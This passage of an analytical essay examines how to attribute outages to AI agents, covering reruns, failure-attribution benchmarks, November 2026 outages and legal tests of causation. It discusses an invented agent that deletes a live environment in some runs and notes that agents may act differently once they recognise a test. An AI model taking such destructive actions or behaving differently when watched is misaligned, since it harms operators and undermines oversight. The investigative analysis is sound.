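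Companies may also delete records before anyone knows they matter. In 2025, Anthropic stored prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. In the variant of the Microsoft outage, about four months passed between the model's work and the failure, so the prompts might have been gone unless Microsoft had kept its own copy. Prompts can contain personal information, which is a good reason not to keep all of them forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer where an incident would be more likely or more severe, and giving investigators full logs while publishing redacted ones. Prompts used to write code for a global email service would be obvious candidates for longer storage.

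*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". The practical obstacle is that a company has to decide what to record before an outage happens, when the records seem least useful.

### How to rerun the task

With good records, investigators can test a baseline as follows:

1. Restore the systems, files, permissions and tools to their state just before the agent acted, in an isolated copy where a deletion harms nobody.
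2. Check the copy by repeating what really happened and comparing the results with the original log.
3. Give the original agent the same task many times, and count how often it does the damage.
4. Swap one component, such as the model, and repeat the task equally often with everything else unchanged.
5. Compare the two rates.

The second step is easy to underestimate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When the researchers saved that position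 too, every copy matched the original.

No AI model took part in that test, and the differences did not change the final result of any task, so we don't know how much they would matter in an investigation. But the test shows that investigators can't check a restoration just by comparing copies with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every such study to report how closely its restored runs agreed with the real run.

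The third step is necessary because an agent may respond differently to the same request. If investigators swapped the model, ran the task once and saw no deletion, the original agent might also have avoided the deletion on a second try. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated online shop where agents had failed at tasks such as issuing refunds. The researchers returned to a random step in each failed run, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue. Without any correction, the agent then completed the task in 27.7% of attempts.

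Canale and Soulis test a correction by comparing it with a placebo. They restore the state before the chosen step, replace the agent's action with the proposed one, and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action, which serves as the placebo. They credit the correction only with the difference between the two success rates.

Investigators also have to decide where in the original run to start the rerun. If they restore the moment after the agent wrote a plan to delete the environment, the agent will probably carry out the plan nearly every time, so the rerun tests whether anything could still have stopped the deletion. If they start from the engineer's request, the agent may choose a different plan, which lets them test whether it was a good idea to give it the task at all.

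A rerun can also swap something the agent read. Amazon's AI tool gave bad advice from an outdated wiki, and Amazon could ask it the same question many times with the old page and many times with a corrected one. If the bad advice disappeared with the corrected page, the wiki made a difference, but if the advice still came up often, the tool was drawing on something else.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test environment before blaming the agent, because a broken dependency or a wrong permission can make a correct action look like a mistake. Rerunning the same agent in a different environment shows whether the agent or the environment caused the failure.

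### Thirty deletions in 200 runs

Suppose investigators restore the billing service and give the agent the same task 200 times, and it deletes the live environment in 30 runs. They then test three alternatives, each 200 times. The first replaces the agent's model with model A, the second replaces it with model B, and the third keeps the original agent but requires a reviewer's approval. These numbers are invented.

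| Setup | Runs with a deletion | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.4% to 20.7% |
| Model A | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| Model B | 26 of 200 | 13% | 8.7% to 18.5% |
| Original agent with approval | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |

The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals for the original agent and model A are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The original agent deleted the environment 30 times as often as model A, but this ratio is uncertain because model A deleted it only once. A standard approximation gives a range of about 4 to 220 for the ratio.

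We can apply these rates to the real outage using the reasoning behind the attributable fraction. For every 30 deletions by the original agent, we would expect one by model A. At least 29 of the 30, or 97%, would not have happened with model A. If the true ratio is only 4, this minimum falls to about 75%. Either way, the company would probably have avoided the outage by using model A. Because both models had the same task, a difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

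The rerun also shows that the deletion was not typical of the original agent, which left the environment alone in 85% of runs. That doesn't excuse the agent, because a company that gives it ten such tasks should expect one or two deletions.

Investigators should compare the rates at which agents avoid the deletion. Model B avoided it in 87% of runs and the original agent in 85%, so the outage would probably not have happened with model B, but the same is true of asking the original agent again. The difference is 2 percentage points, and the data are consistent with model B being anywhere from 5 points worse to 9 points better. These runs give no good reason to think that choosing the original agent over model B mattered. On Lewis's later account of processes that involve chance, that choice was not a cause of the outage.

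In the last setup, the reviewer rejected 27 of 30 deletions. The company could therefore have greatly reduced the risk by choosing model A or by requiring approval. Both results are correct and they don't conflict, but someone who wants to blame the agent will cite the result for model A, and someone who wants to blame the company's procedures the result for approval.

None of these runs compares the agent with an engineer, the comparison many people have in mind when they ask whether AI caused an outage. Engineers are harder to test because they remember the task after doing it once. If ten engineers each tried it and none deleted the environment, the 95% confidence interval for their deletion rate would still run from 0 to about 31%, so such a test can't show that engineers are safer than the agent.

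### What a rerun cannot restore

The original model may no longer exist, because vendors retire models and change the software around them, sometimes without changing the product's name. If a successor never deletes the environment, that is little evidence of how the original would behave. Investigators can avoid this problem if the company used a model with downloadable weights and kept a copy. For models that run on a vendor's servers, Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible, in which case investigators can only compare rates over many runs.

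Some of the original state may also be missing. Canale and Soulis could check every restoration exactly because their shop is a small simulation where the same actions always have the same results. A real cloud service depends on other services, which have changed since the outage and may belong to other companies. Deleting an environment can destroy the settings an investigator would need to restore it.

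Even a perfect copy of the live system has no customers, so an agent that checks for traffic before deleting an environment will find none and may reasonably conclude that nobody is using it. The rerun would then exaggerate how often the agent deletes live systems. Investigators can add simulated traffic, but an agent that recognises the simulation may be more or less careful than usual. Human reviewers who know they are part of a test will probably read the plans more carefully than usual.

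It takes many reruns to detect a rare failure. If the agent deleted the environment once in every 1,000 tasks, 200 reruns would include no deletions about 82% of the time. We could conclude from a clean result only that deletions are not common. When the evidence fits more than one plausible cause, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the cause as unresolved, which is better than choosing the most convenient one.

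### Whether AI can find the failing step

Investigators could save time by using a language model to find where in the logs to start. *Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two scores that researchers report. Step accuracy is how often the model identifies the right step, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. The best methods in the original *Who&When* study reached 53.5% agent accuracy but only 14.2% step accuracy.

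Those results are out of date, and they were partly due to the test itself. In and colleagues argue that one label per failure is too few, because a model can give a reasonable answer that differs from the label. When they asked language models several times and compared the answers with those of several experts, the models did much better than the earlier results suggested. A model can also score well by guessing. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests.

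*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputed labels by creating failures with a known cause. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserts one error. The run is kept only if it now fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs produced this way. The method shows that the inserted error made a difference, but real outages have no inserted error and often require several conditions at once.

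Canale and Soulis tested whether a model can repair a failure by changing one action. They gave 13 recent models the complete logs of 62 failed runs in the simulated shop. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the majority of the other models about which step to name, but ranked eighth at repairing failures. A successful repair does not necessarily reveal the original cause, because changing a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake.

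The invented billing outage would not have qualified for this test. Canale and Soulis included only failures that the agent repeated at least 80% of the time when they restarted it, and the billing agent deletes the environment in only 15% of runs. The models' scores are therefore weak evidence about occasional failures, which may include many of the worst outages.

Researchers have separate tests for failures in ordinary software. OpenRCA, published in 2025, contains 335 failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. A model may have to identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault and when it began. The best system that year, Claude 3.5 with an agent built for the task, solved 11.34% of cases.

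By August 2026, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) had reported scores of 72.7% on the telecom cases, 64.2% on the bank's and 37.1% on the market's, using GPT-5.5. The researchers let the system learn from each company's earlier failures and tested it on the last 20% of those failures, which made it comparable to an investigator who already knew the company. Without that learning, it scored 54.5%, 46.4% and 26.8%. The telecom scores are all multiples of one eleventh, so they probably come from only 11 cases.

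In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 90 cases from eight collections, including OpenRCA and its successor. They found that models did best when they could choose what to examine. In these simple setups, three mid-priced models named the faulty component first in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for agents that followed researchers' fixed procedures. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best single result, at 88.9%.

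One case shows why the fixed procedures did worse. An inventory service had stopped receiving requests but reported no errors. The shopping cart service that depended on it recorded 609 refused connections, up from 43 before the fault. A model that could search the logs traced these errors to the inventory service, while an agent whose fixed procedure didn't include reading the logs identified the shopping cart service as the cause.

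These impressive scores come from a task that is easier than explaining a large outage. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults and asked only which component was faulty. By that standard, a model could get full marks on the Microsoft outage by naming the gateway, without mentioning the July update, the maintenance or the Teams traffic. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a similar test, even penalises models for naming contributing components besides the root cause, according to its Hugging Face page. A model that does well on such tests may have learned to stop looking once it has found one cause.

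A model can also reach the correct answer by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) summarises a finding from OpenRCA 2.0 that the evidence did not support a large share of the models' correct answers. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found that the agent published with OpenRCA often picked the first anomaly it found without examining all the files. An investigator should therefore ask a model for the log entries it based its answer on, and test the answer with a rerun where possible.

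The test closest to the dispute about AI and outages is in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where human reviewers and automated judges decided whether an agent failed through its own mistake or because the task was defective. The human reviewers agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.929 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, scored 0.833 for agreement with the humans. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. A company that used such a judge after an outage might wrongly blame its own systems and leave the agent unchanged.

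## How far back in the chain an AI contribution still counts

If an AI agent acted just before a failure, investigators can rerun its task. In several American outages of November 2026, AI's suspected role came earlier. The suspicion is that AI models found security flaws, staff hurried to install patches, and some patches broke the systems they were meant to protect. People who accept this account can still disagree about whether finding the flaws was close enough to the outages to count as a cause. Lawyers call this the problem of remoteness and have several tests for it.

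### The banks and the National Security Agency

On Monday 16 November, four days after Microsoft's email service failed, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts. A spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). He said other banks had slow transactions only when dealing with Chase. But Forlini (2026) writes in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, so the number of bank outages is uncertain.

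The next day, the internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) employees use for classified information went down. The agency called it "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026).

Neither JPMorgan nor the NSA mentioned AI in these statements. The connection came from Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said AI was finding flaws so quickly that companies and agencies felt great pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once". His statement was preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) points out that it did not name any affected system or establish a common cause. A spokesperson for his team went further and told Forlini that botched patches were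 linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks.

The Washington Sun published a similar account based on three anonymous sources. The sources said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026) retold the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and noted that her publication had not verified it.

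Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so his staff may well know what happened there. But the Sun's sources may have been describing the same conversations, in which case the two reports are one piece of evidence. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check by a small website, rates the Sun's main claim misleading because the official explanations contradict it. That rating seems too strong, because a patch can contain a software bug and organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. The official explanations are compatible with the Sun's account, though they don't confirm it.

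JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said at a defence forum on 5 December that a mistake in a software upgrade had caused the bank's outage, according to a Chinese-language summary, CFi.CN's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙警告：匆忙防御AI威胁将致10倍错误* (2026). He also said that companies were changing their systems ten times as fast as before because of AI threats, that staff were exhausted after six months of this, and that he expected ten times as many errors. By his account, AI has sped up such changes in general, but he apparently did not say that this upgrade fixed a flaw an AI had found.

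The general trend is easier to establish than the cause of a single outage. Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If AI accounts for the whole increase, about 88% of those fixes would not have been in the update without it. But this percentage covers only Microsoft's security fixes. Banks also upgrade software to add features or replace old equipment, so we can't use it to estimate how likely it is that JPMorgan was fixing a flaw found by AI. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought the outages were likely connected to patching. To prove that connection for one outage, an investigator would need to know which change broke the system, what the change was for, who or what had found the flaw, and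 whether a slower schedule would have prevented the mistake.

Headlines tend to leave out steps in this chain. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, retells the Sun's report and mentions that there is "nuance in exactly how" AI was involved, but the full headline says that AI "caused the massive outages". His list of those outages includes the nationwide halt to air traffic on 13 November, whose known causes did not involve patching flaws found by AI.

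### The air-traffic ground stop of 13 November

That Friday afternoon, radar and radio data became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,500 cancelled flights but did not attribute all of them to the stop.

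On the evening of the nationwide ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled out SMART, an AI system that gives air traffic controllers recommendations, as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). SMART was an obvious possible cause because the FAA had recently introduced it and had just expanded its use. Duffy explained that it was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers' screens.

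Officials did not yet know the underlying cause, and Duffy's argument was incomplete because a program can disrupt a system it isn't connected to, for example by overloading a network that system depends on. Better evidence that SMART was not the cause came later, when the FAA traced a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds to equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the network stabilised once its operator, the contractor L3Harris, blocked both sites. If SMART had been sending the flood from somewhere else, blocking those sites would not have stopped it.

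FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the events in El Dorado to a House committee on 1 December, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). L3Harris technicians had failed to install a new device there in October. When they returned on 13 November, the device was hard to configure because the main fibre optic line had an unnoticed fault. Bedford said a technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

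The companies disagree about what went wrong. L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the new device, said the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and was not a router. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to change its software. HPE says it isn't that manufacturer, and L3Harris would not name the company to Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*).

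Both companies could be right, since a device can follow its settings exactly and still overwhelm older equipment. This would fit well with Leveson's account of accidents in which every part works as designed. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA leader to face Congress* that technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble. Bedford called the outage a "bad installation", but also told the committee about a "design flaw" that had gone unnoticed until three elements combined.

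At a Senate hearing the next day, Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error" and said L3Harris had monitored the network badly. He also admitted that the FAA's oversight had been too weak. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The company welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs. Duffy has an interest in blaming a contractor, and L3Harris has an interest in blaming incompatible equipment.

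None of these rival explanations involves AI. If the FAA had never introduced SMART, the fibre line would still have been faulty and the technician would still have forced the installation through. The work was also part of a programme to replace copper lines with fibre, which had already completed about 3,700 conversions, so the patching story doesn't apply either. In 2009, long before SMART, a technician from L3Harris's predecessor misconfigured a router, which delayed 820 flights. SMART's presence at the FAA and its recent expansion were good reasons to check whether it was involved, but there is no known causal path from it to the ground stop. The tests for remoteness are useful only once there is such a path.

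### What the engineers disagree about

Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the November outages were cascading failures, a problem engineers have known about for decades. Fong-Jones compared them to the gridlock that spreads from one broken traffic light and said they had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI", or with writing code.

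The traffic light comparison fits most of what happened at Microsoft and the FAA, but it starts after the light has failed, so it leaves open whether someone broke the light while rushing to fix a flaw that AI had found. Fong-Jones's denial is about AI's role in writing and releasing code, so it doesn't rule out that AI found a flaw.

David Woods, the safety researcher who opposed ending investigations at human error, is more concerned with the missing safeguards. He told Walker that companies were pushing increasingly complex systems to run faster and cheaper, and were "cutting out the cross checks" and the stress tests. AI can add to that pressure, but so can a budget cut. If a bank skips a test to meet a deadline, Woods's criticism applies whether an AI or an engineer found the flaw.

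Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". An AI tool finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person approving the patch sees only a recommendation. This explanation gives AI a more direct part in the outage, because the tool's advice omits important information. It also suggests that better implementation would solve the problem, a view in which Shah has a commercial interest because he sells AI.

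Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees. He says staff can't always fully test every patch because there are so many, and attackers can exploit known flaws. He thinks this is a necessary phase, and that the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting it collapse.

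Researchers could test Shah and Steinhauer's disagreement by comparing banks' outage rates. If some banks have far fewer outages than others that install as many patches just as quickly, the others are probably implementing the patches badly. If every bank that patches quickly has about the same failure rate, Steinhauer's explanation is more plausible. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

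### Proximate cause

Suppose the Sun's sources are right about one bank. On Monday a model finds a real flaw in the bank's payment system. Managers order a fix by Friday because they fear that attackers have similar models. An engineer installs the patch without a full test, and customers lose access to their money.

If nobody would otherwise have found the flaw for months, the model's discovery was a but-for cause of this outage. But so was the decision to build the payment system. Courts therefore also require a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

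The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, decided in New York in 1928. Railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She lost by four votes to three. The majority held that the guards owed her no duty, because nothing about the package suggested any danger to someone standing so far away. In dissent, William Andrews treated the case as a question of proximate cause. He admitted that the law cuts off a chain of events for reasons of convenience and rough justice, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic.

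Andrews considered several factors together, including how directly one event led to the next and how far apart they were in time and space. By these standards the model's discovery is fairly close to the bank's outage, since the same payment system fails within a week. But each step between them was a human decision, and Andrews gave no formula for how to weigh that. Other lawyers have tried to find more definite rules, but their tests apply to the conduct of people and companies. Using them in a case involving an AI model therefore means examining the company that sold it or the bank that used it.

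### A free human act in between

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate act by another person usually breaks the causal chain. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken, and a breeze spreads the flames. The smoker caused the fire. But if the flames were about to go out and a second person deliberately poured petrol on them, the second person caused it.

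The bank's engineer chose to install the patch, but that choice doesn't break the chain between the model's discovery and the outage. The engineer did not want an outage and was trying to prevent an attack, and Hart and Honoré did not regard an act as fully free if someone did it to avert a danger or fulfil a duty. The model's discovery can therefore still count as a cause.

The actual pressure on the bank then becomes important. If criminals were already using the flaw against other banks, the managers had little choice about the deadline. If they chose Friday only because it would look good in a report to the board, they had more choice, and the link to AI is weaker.

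The test gives a strange result if an attacker uses a similar model to find the flaw first and shuts down the bank on purpose. The attacker's free and deliberate act breaks the causal chain, so the attacker's model is not a cause of the outage, yet the bank's model is a cause if the outage happens while the bank is defending itself. Hart and Honoré could reply that someone may still be responsible for giving another person the opportunity to do harm, like a house-sitter who leaves the door unlocked and a thief gets in. By that reasoning, the seller of the attacker's model might be responsible if it failed to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

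### Foreseeability

Another approach is to count only the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding at a wharf ignited the oil, and the wharf burned. The Privy Council, a British court that then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the company in charge of the ship was not liable, because it could not reasonably have foreseen that this oil would burn on water. In a second case about the same fire, the court heard different evidence and decided that the ship's engineer should have foreseen a small risk of fire.

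A bank can foresee that a rushed patch may break something. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The seller of a model that finds flaws can also foresee that it will lead to many patches. Forlini cites a CNBC report from October 2026 that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 internal staff. After Dimon's warning, it will be even harder for anyone to claim that the next such outage was unforeseeable.

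Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. In October, people could foresee that a patch could disrupt a bank, but not that JPMorgan and the NSA could have outages on consecutive days. After 68 successful installations, the FAA had reason not to expect a flood of messages from El Dorado, but the 2009 outage had already shown that one badly configured router can delay flights across the country. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, which makes the test easier to meet.

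It would also be odd if the model's discovery became more of a cause just because more people had warned about such outages. Warnings change what people ought to have done, so foreseeability is more useful for assigning responsibility or blame than for establishing what made a difference.

### Harm within the risk

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made someone's conduct wrongful. In its example, a hunter gives a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it and breaks someone's toe. Giving the child the gun was wrongful because it might go off, not because it might fall on someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe.

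Installing a patch without a proper test is unsafe because the patch might break the system, as it does in the example. The untested installation therefore counts, and so does an order that leaves no time for testing. The bank did nothing unsafe by searching its own software for flaws, so by this standard responsibility begins with how it responded to what it found.

Either of two facts could make the AI count as a cause after all. The first is that the model recommended a particular fix without mentioning that another system depended on the old code, as Shah fears. The outage would then fall within the risk of giving incomplete advice. The second is that the developer released the model to everyone without giving defenders time to prepare. The outage would fall within the danger of such a release if that danger includes forcing thousands of organisations to repair their systems at the same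 time, but not if it covers only the main danger, which is attacks by criminals.

The table applies the tests to the bank example.

| Test | The model finds the flaw | Managers demand a fix by Friday | The engineer skips the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Counts if nobody else would have found it in time | Counts if a later deadline would have allowed a full test | Counts if the test would have revealed the fault |
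| Free human act | Counts, because later decisions were made under pressure | Counts | Counts |
| Foreseeability | Probably counts, given the known flood of patches | Counts | Counts |
| Harm within the risk | Does not count, unless the model's advice was unsafe | Counts if the deadline was unreasonable | Counts if skipping the test was unreasonable |

The tests give different results mainly for the discovery. The last test is the most useful for deciding who should pay, because it connects responsibility to something a person or company should have done differently. An incident record has a different purpose, so the discovery still belongs in its field for AI's role.

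The tests also show that remoteness does not depend mainly on time. In the variant where AI wrote Microsoft's July change, the outage came about four months later. The faulty code would still be in the chain under all three of the lawyers' tests, because nobody deliberately caused the failure, bad gateway code can foreseeably bring down a gateway, and that risk is the reason for testing it. At the bank, less than a week passes, but the model only points out a real flaw, and people decide what to do about it.

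### Outages that the patches prevented

Steinhauer's comparison with the bridge suggests that it is unfair to count the outages that patches cause without also counting those they prevent. A patch that causes an outage is still its cause even if it prevents others, just as a surgeon's cut causes a scar even if the operation saves the patient's life. But anyone deciding whether to use AI to find flaws, or how quickly to install the patches, has to consider both the outages caused and those prevented.

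Suppose a bank has 1,000 patches to install. If it installs them all immediately, 1% cause a four-hour outage, for a total of 40 hours. If it tests them for a week first, only 0.2% cause an outage, for a total of 8 hours. Testing avoids 32 hours of outages but gives attackers an extra week. If a successful attack shuts down the bank's systems for 120 hours, the two policies cause the same downtime on average when the extra week leads to 32/120, or about 0.27, successful attacks, which is one for every 3,750 flaws. If attackers exploit more than that, the bank should install the patches immediately, even though it will have more accidental outages.

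These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how attackers' use of an AI tool can make it reasonable to hurry. The result depends heavily on how long an attack lasts and how effective the tests are. A bank that could test its most important patches in a day would have a third option, which may be better than the other two.

Whether AI deserves credit when patches prevent attacks depends on the baseline. If attackers have AI anyway, a bank that uses it to find its own flaws is better protected than one that doesn't. If nobody had AI, attackers would find fewer flaws, and many of the attacks that the patches now prevent would be impossible. Dimon seems to have been making this point when he compared using advanced AI for cyber defence with buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, as reported in EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026). The analogy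 is a little unfair, because the flaws were already in the software and human attackers would have found some of them without AI.

Prevented outages are also hard to count. As Fong-Jones told Walker, "No one notices when things go right." But companies can record attempts to exploit flaws they have already patched, and how long after each patch the attempts came. If attacks usually come within days, rushing patches probably prevents many outages. If they come months later or never, banks could spend another week testing at little risk.

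## Whether investigators and the public agree on what to blame

L3Harris and HPE each had money at stake when they disagreed about the ground stop, but trained analysts with nothing to lose also disagree about causes. In experiments, they agree fairly well on what did not contribute to an accident, and much less on what did.

### How far trained analysts agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two analysts' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if the two rates are equal.

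Suppose two analysts each name AI as a cause in 10 of 100 outages, but only 5 of those outages are the same. They agree on 90 outages, 5 where both name AI and 85 where neither does. If each had picked 10 outages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa is therefore (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.44. Despite their high overall agreement, the analysts disagree on 10 of the 15 outages in which at least one of them named AI. Similarly, in *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers checked 500 diagrams of how failures spread through software and agreed on 97.4% of them, but kappa was only 0.59 because both accepted nearly every diagram.

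Many of the larger studies of agreement concern the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation accidents. It has 19 categories on four levels, from a person's unsafe act up to the organisation. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 people with HFACS training classify 95 causes from real accident reports. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.79 for the level and 0.67 for the category. It was 0.82 for the category "physical environment" but only 0.46 for "decision error".

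HFACS has no category for a decision by an AI agent. An analyst coding the Kiro outage might choose "technological environment" for the agent, "decision error" for the engineer or "inadequate supervision" for the engineer's managers. Agreement on each category was below the overall figure, at 0.65, 0.46 and 0.51 respectively.

Ergai's coders had an easier task than an investigator, because they received each cause as a short statement. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an Additional Level of Granularity*, asked 123 American naval aviators to find the causes themselves. Each read about one of two real accidents and chose from 147 detailed codes. Only seven codes were chosen by at least half of the 58 aviators who read about a plane accident, and none of the seven reached the level of agreement that O'Connor considered substantial. Of the 139 codes that most of the 58 rejected, 72% reached that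 level.

Two experts had chosen a total of 47 codes across the two accidents. For 15 of these, significantly more aviators agreed with the experts than chance would predict, and for 17, significantly more disagreed. Teams also disagreed about which codes to select. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 trainee safety officers into 30 simulated investigation boards. Average agreement between boards was at least 50% for 91% of the codes they left out, but for only 14.6% of those they selected.

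These results led to a dispute about whether HFACS works. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the review misrepresented three of the papers, whose good overall scores came from agreement on codes that clearly did not apply. By then, the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents this way. Shappell, who also supervised Ergai's work, replied that the military's 147 extra codes were not part of HFACS, and that reducing their number would have been wiser than discarding the system.

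Analysts agree more easily when they have fewer codes to choose from. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of services that run AI models into four broad groups, such as infrastructure and model configuration. When the researchers had 31 of the incidents labelled again, kappa was 0.89. But broad categories give less information. Analysts could probably agree that AI was "involved" in the Kiro outage and still disagree about everything Amazon and its critics were arguing over.

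### Several methods applied to one accident

Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on a 2008 accident in New Zealand in which six students and their teacher drowned on a guided walk through a gorge. The results differed significantly, but a different analyst used each method, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Salmon and colleagues recommended a modified AcciMap with a list of typical failures for the field in question.

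*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) summarises a comparison of four independent analyses of the 2014 sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. The analyses that used the STAMP method shared 65% of their causal factors, and those that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%. Four analyses is a small sample, but the results suggest that the choice of method can affect the list of causes more than the choice of analyst does.

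The 2023 study used the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. After a short training session, 30 safety professionals analysed the crash with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links causes to a network of tasks, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. The researchers compared each analyst's two attempts, and compared the second attempts of ten experienced participants with one another. The table gives the typical share of answers that matched.

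| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 56% | 42% |
| CAST | 54% | 57% |
| AcciNet | 55% | 42% |

All three methods fell well short of the 80% that the researchers regarded as acceptable. The researchers gave participants a list of causes to put in the right places, so participants did not have to find the causes themselves. Agreement was lowest on the arrows between causes in AcciMap, where different analysts matched only 27% of the time. An analyst would use an arrow to record, for example, that Amazon's target for AI use led an engineer to rely on Kiro.

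Most participants were new to the methods and had only an hour for each analysis, so experienced investigators with more time might do better. CAST's advantage over the other methods also somewhat supports Leveson's approach, although the researchers supplied the control structure that an investigator normally draws.

### Finding what one looks for

Investigators may also disagree because they start with different ideas of how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight treated accidents as the result of several factors linked in chains of cause and effect, and generally directed investigators towards people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and typically become the list of problems to fix.

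The study covers what manuals recommend, not how closely investigators follow them. But if a manual doesn't include a question about who or what wrote a faulty change, a busy investigator will probably not find out. Conversely, a company that adds a question about AI after bad publicity will record more outages involving AI, even if nothing else has changed.

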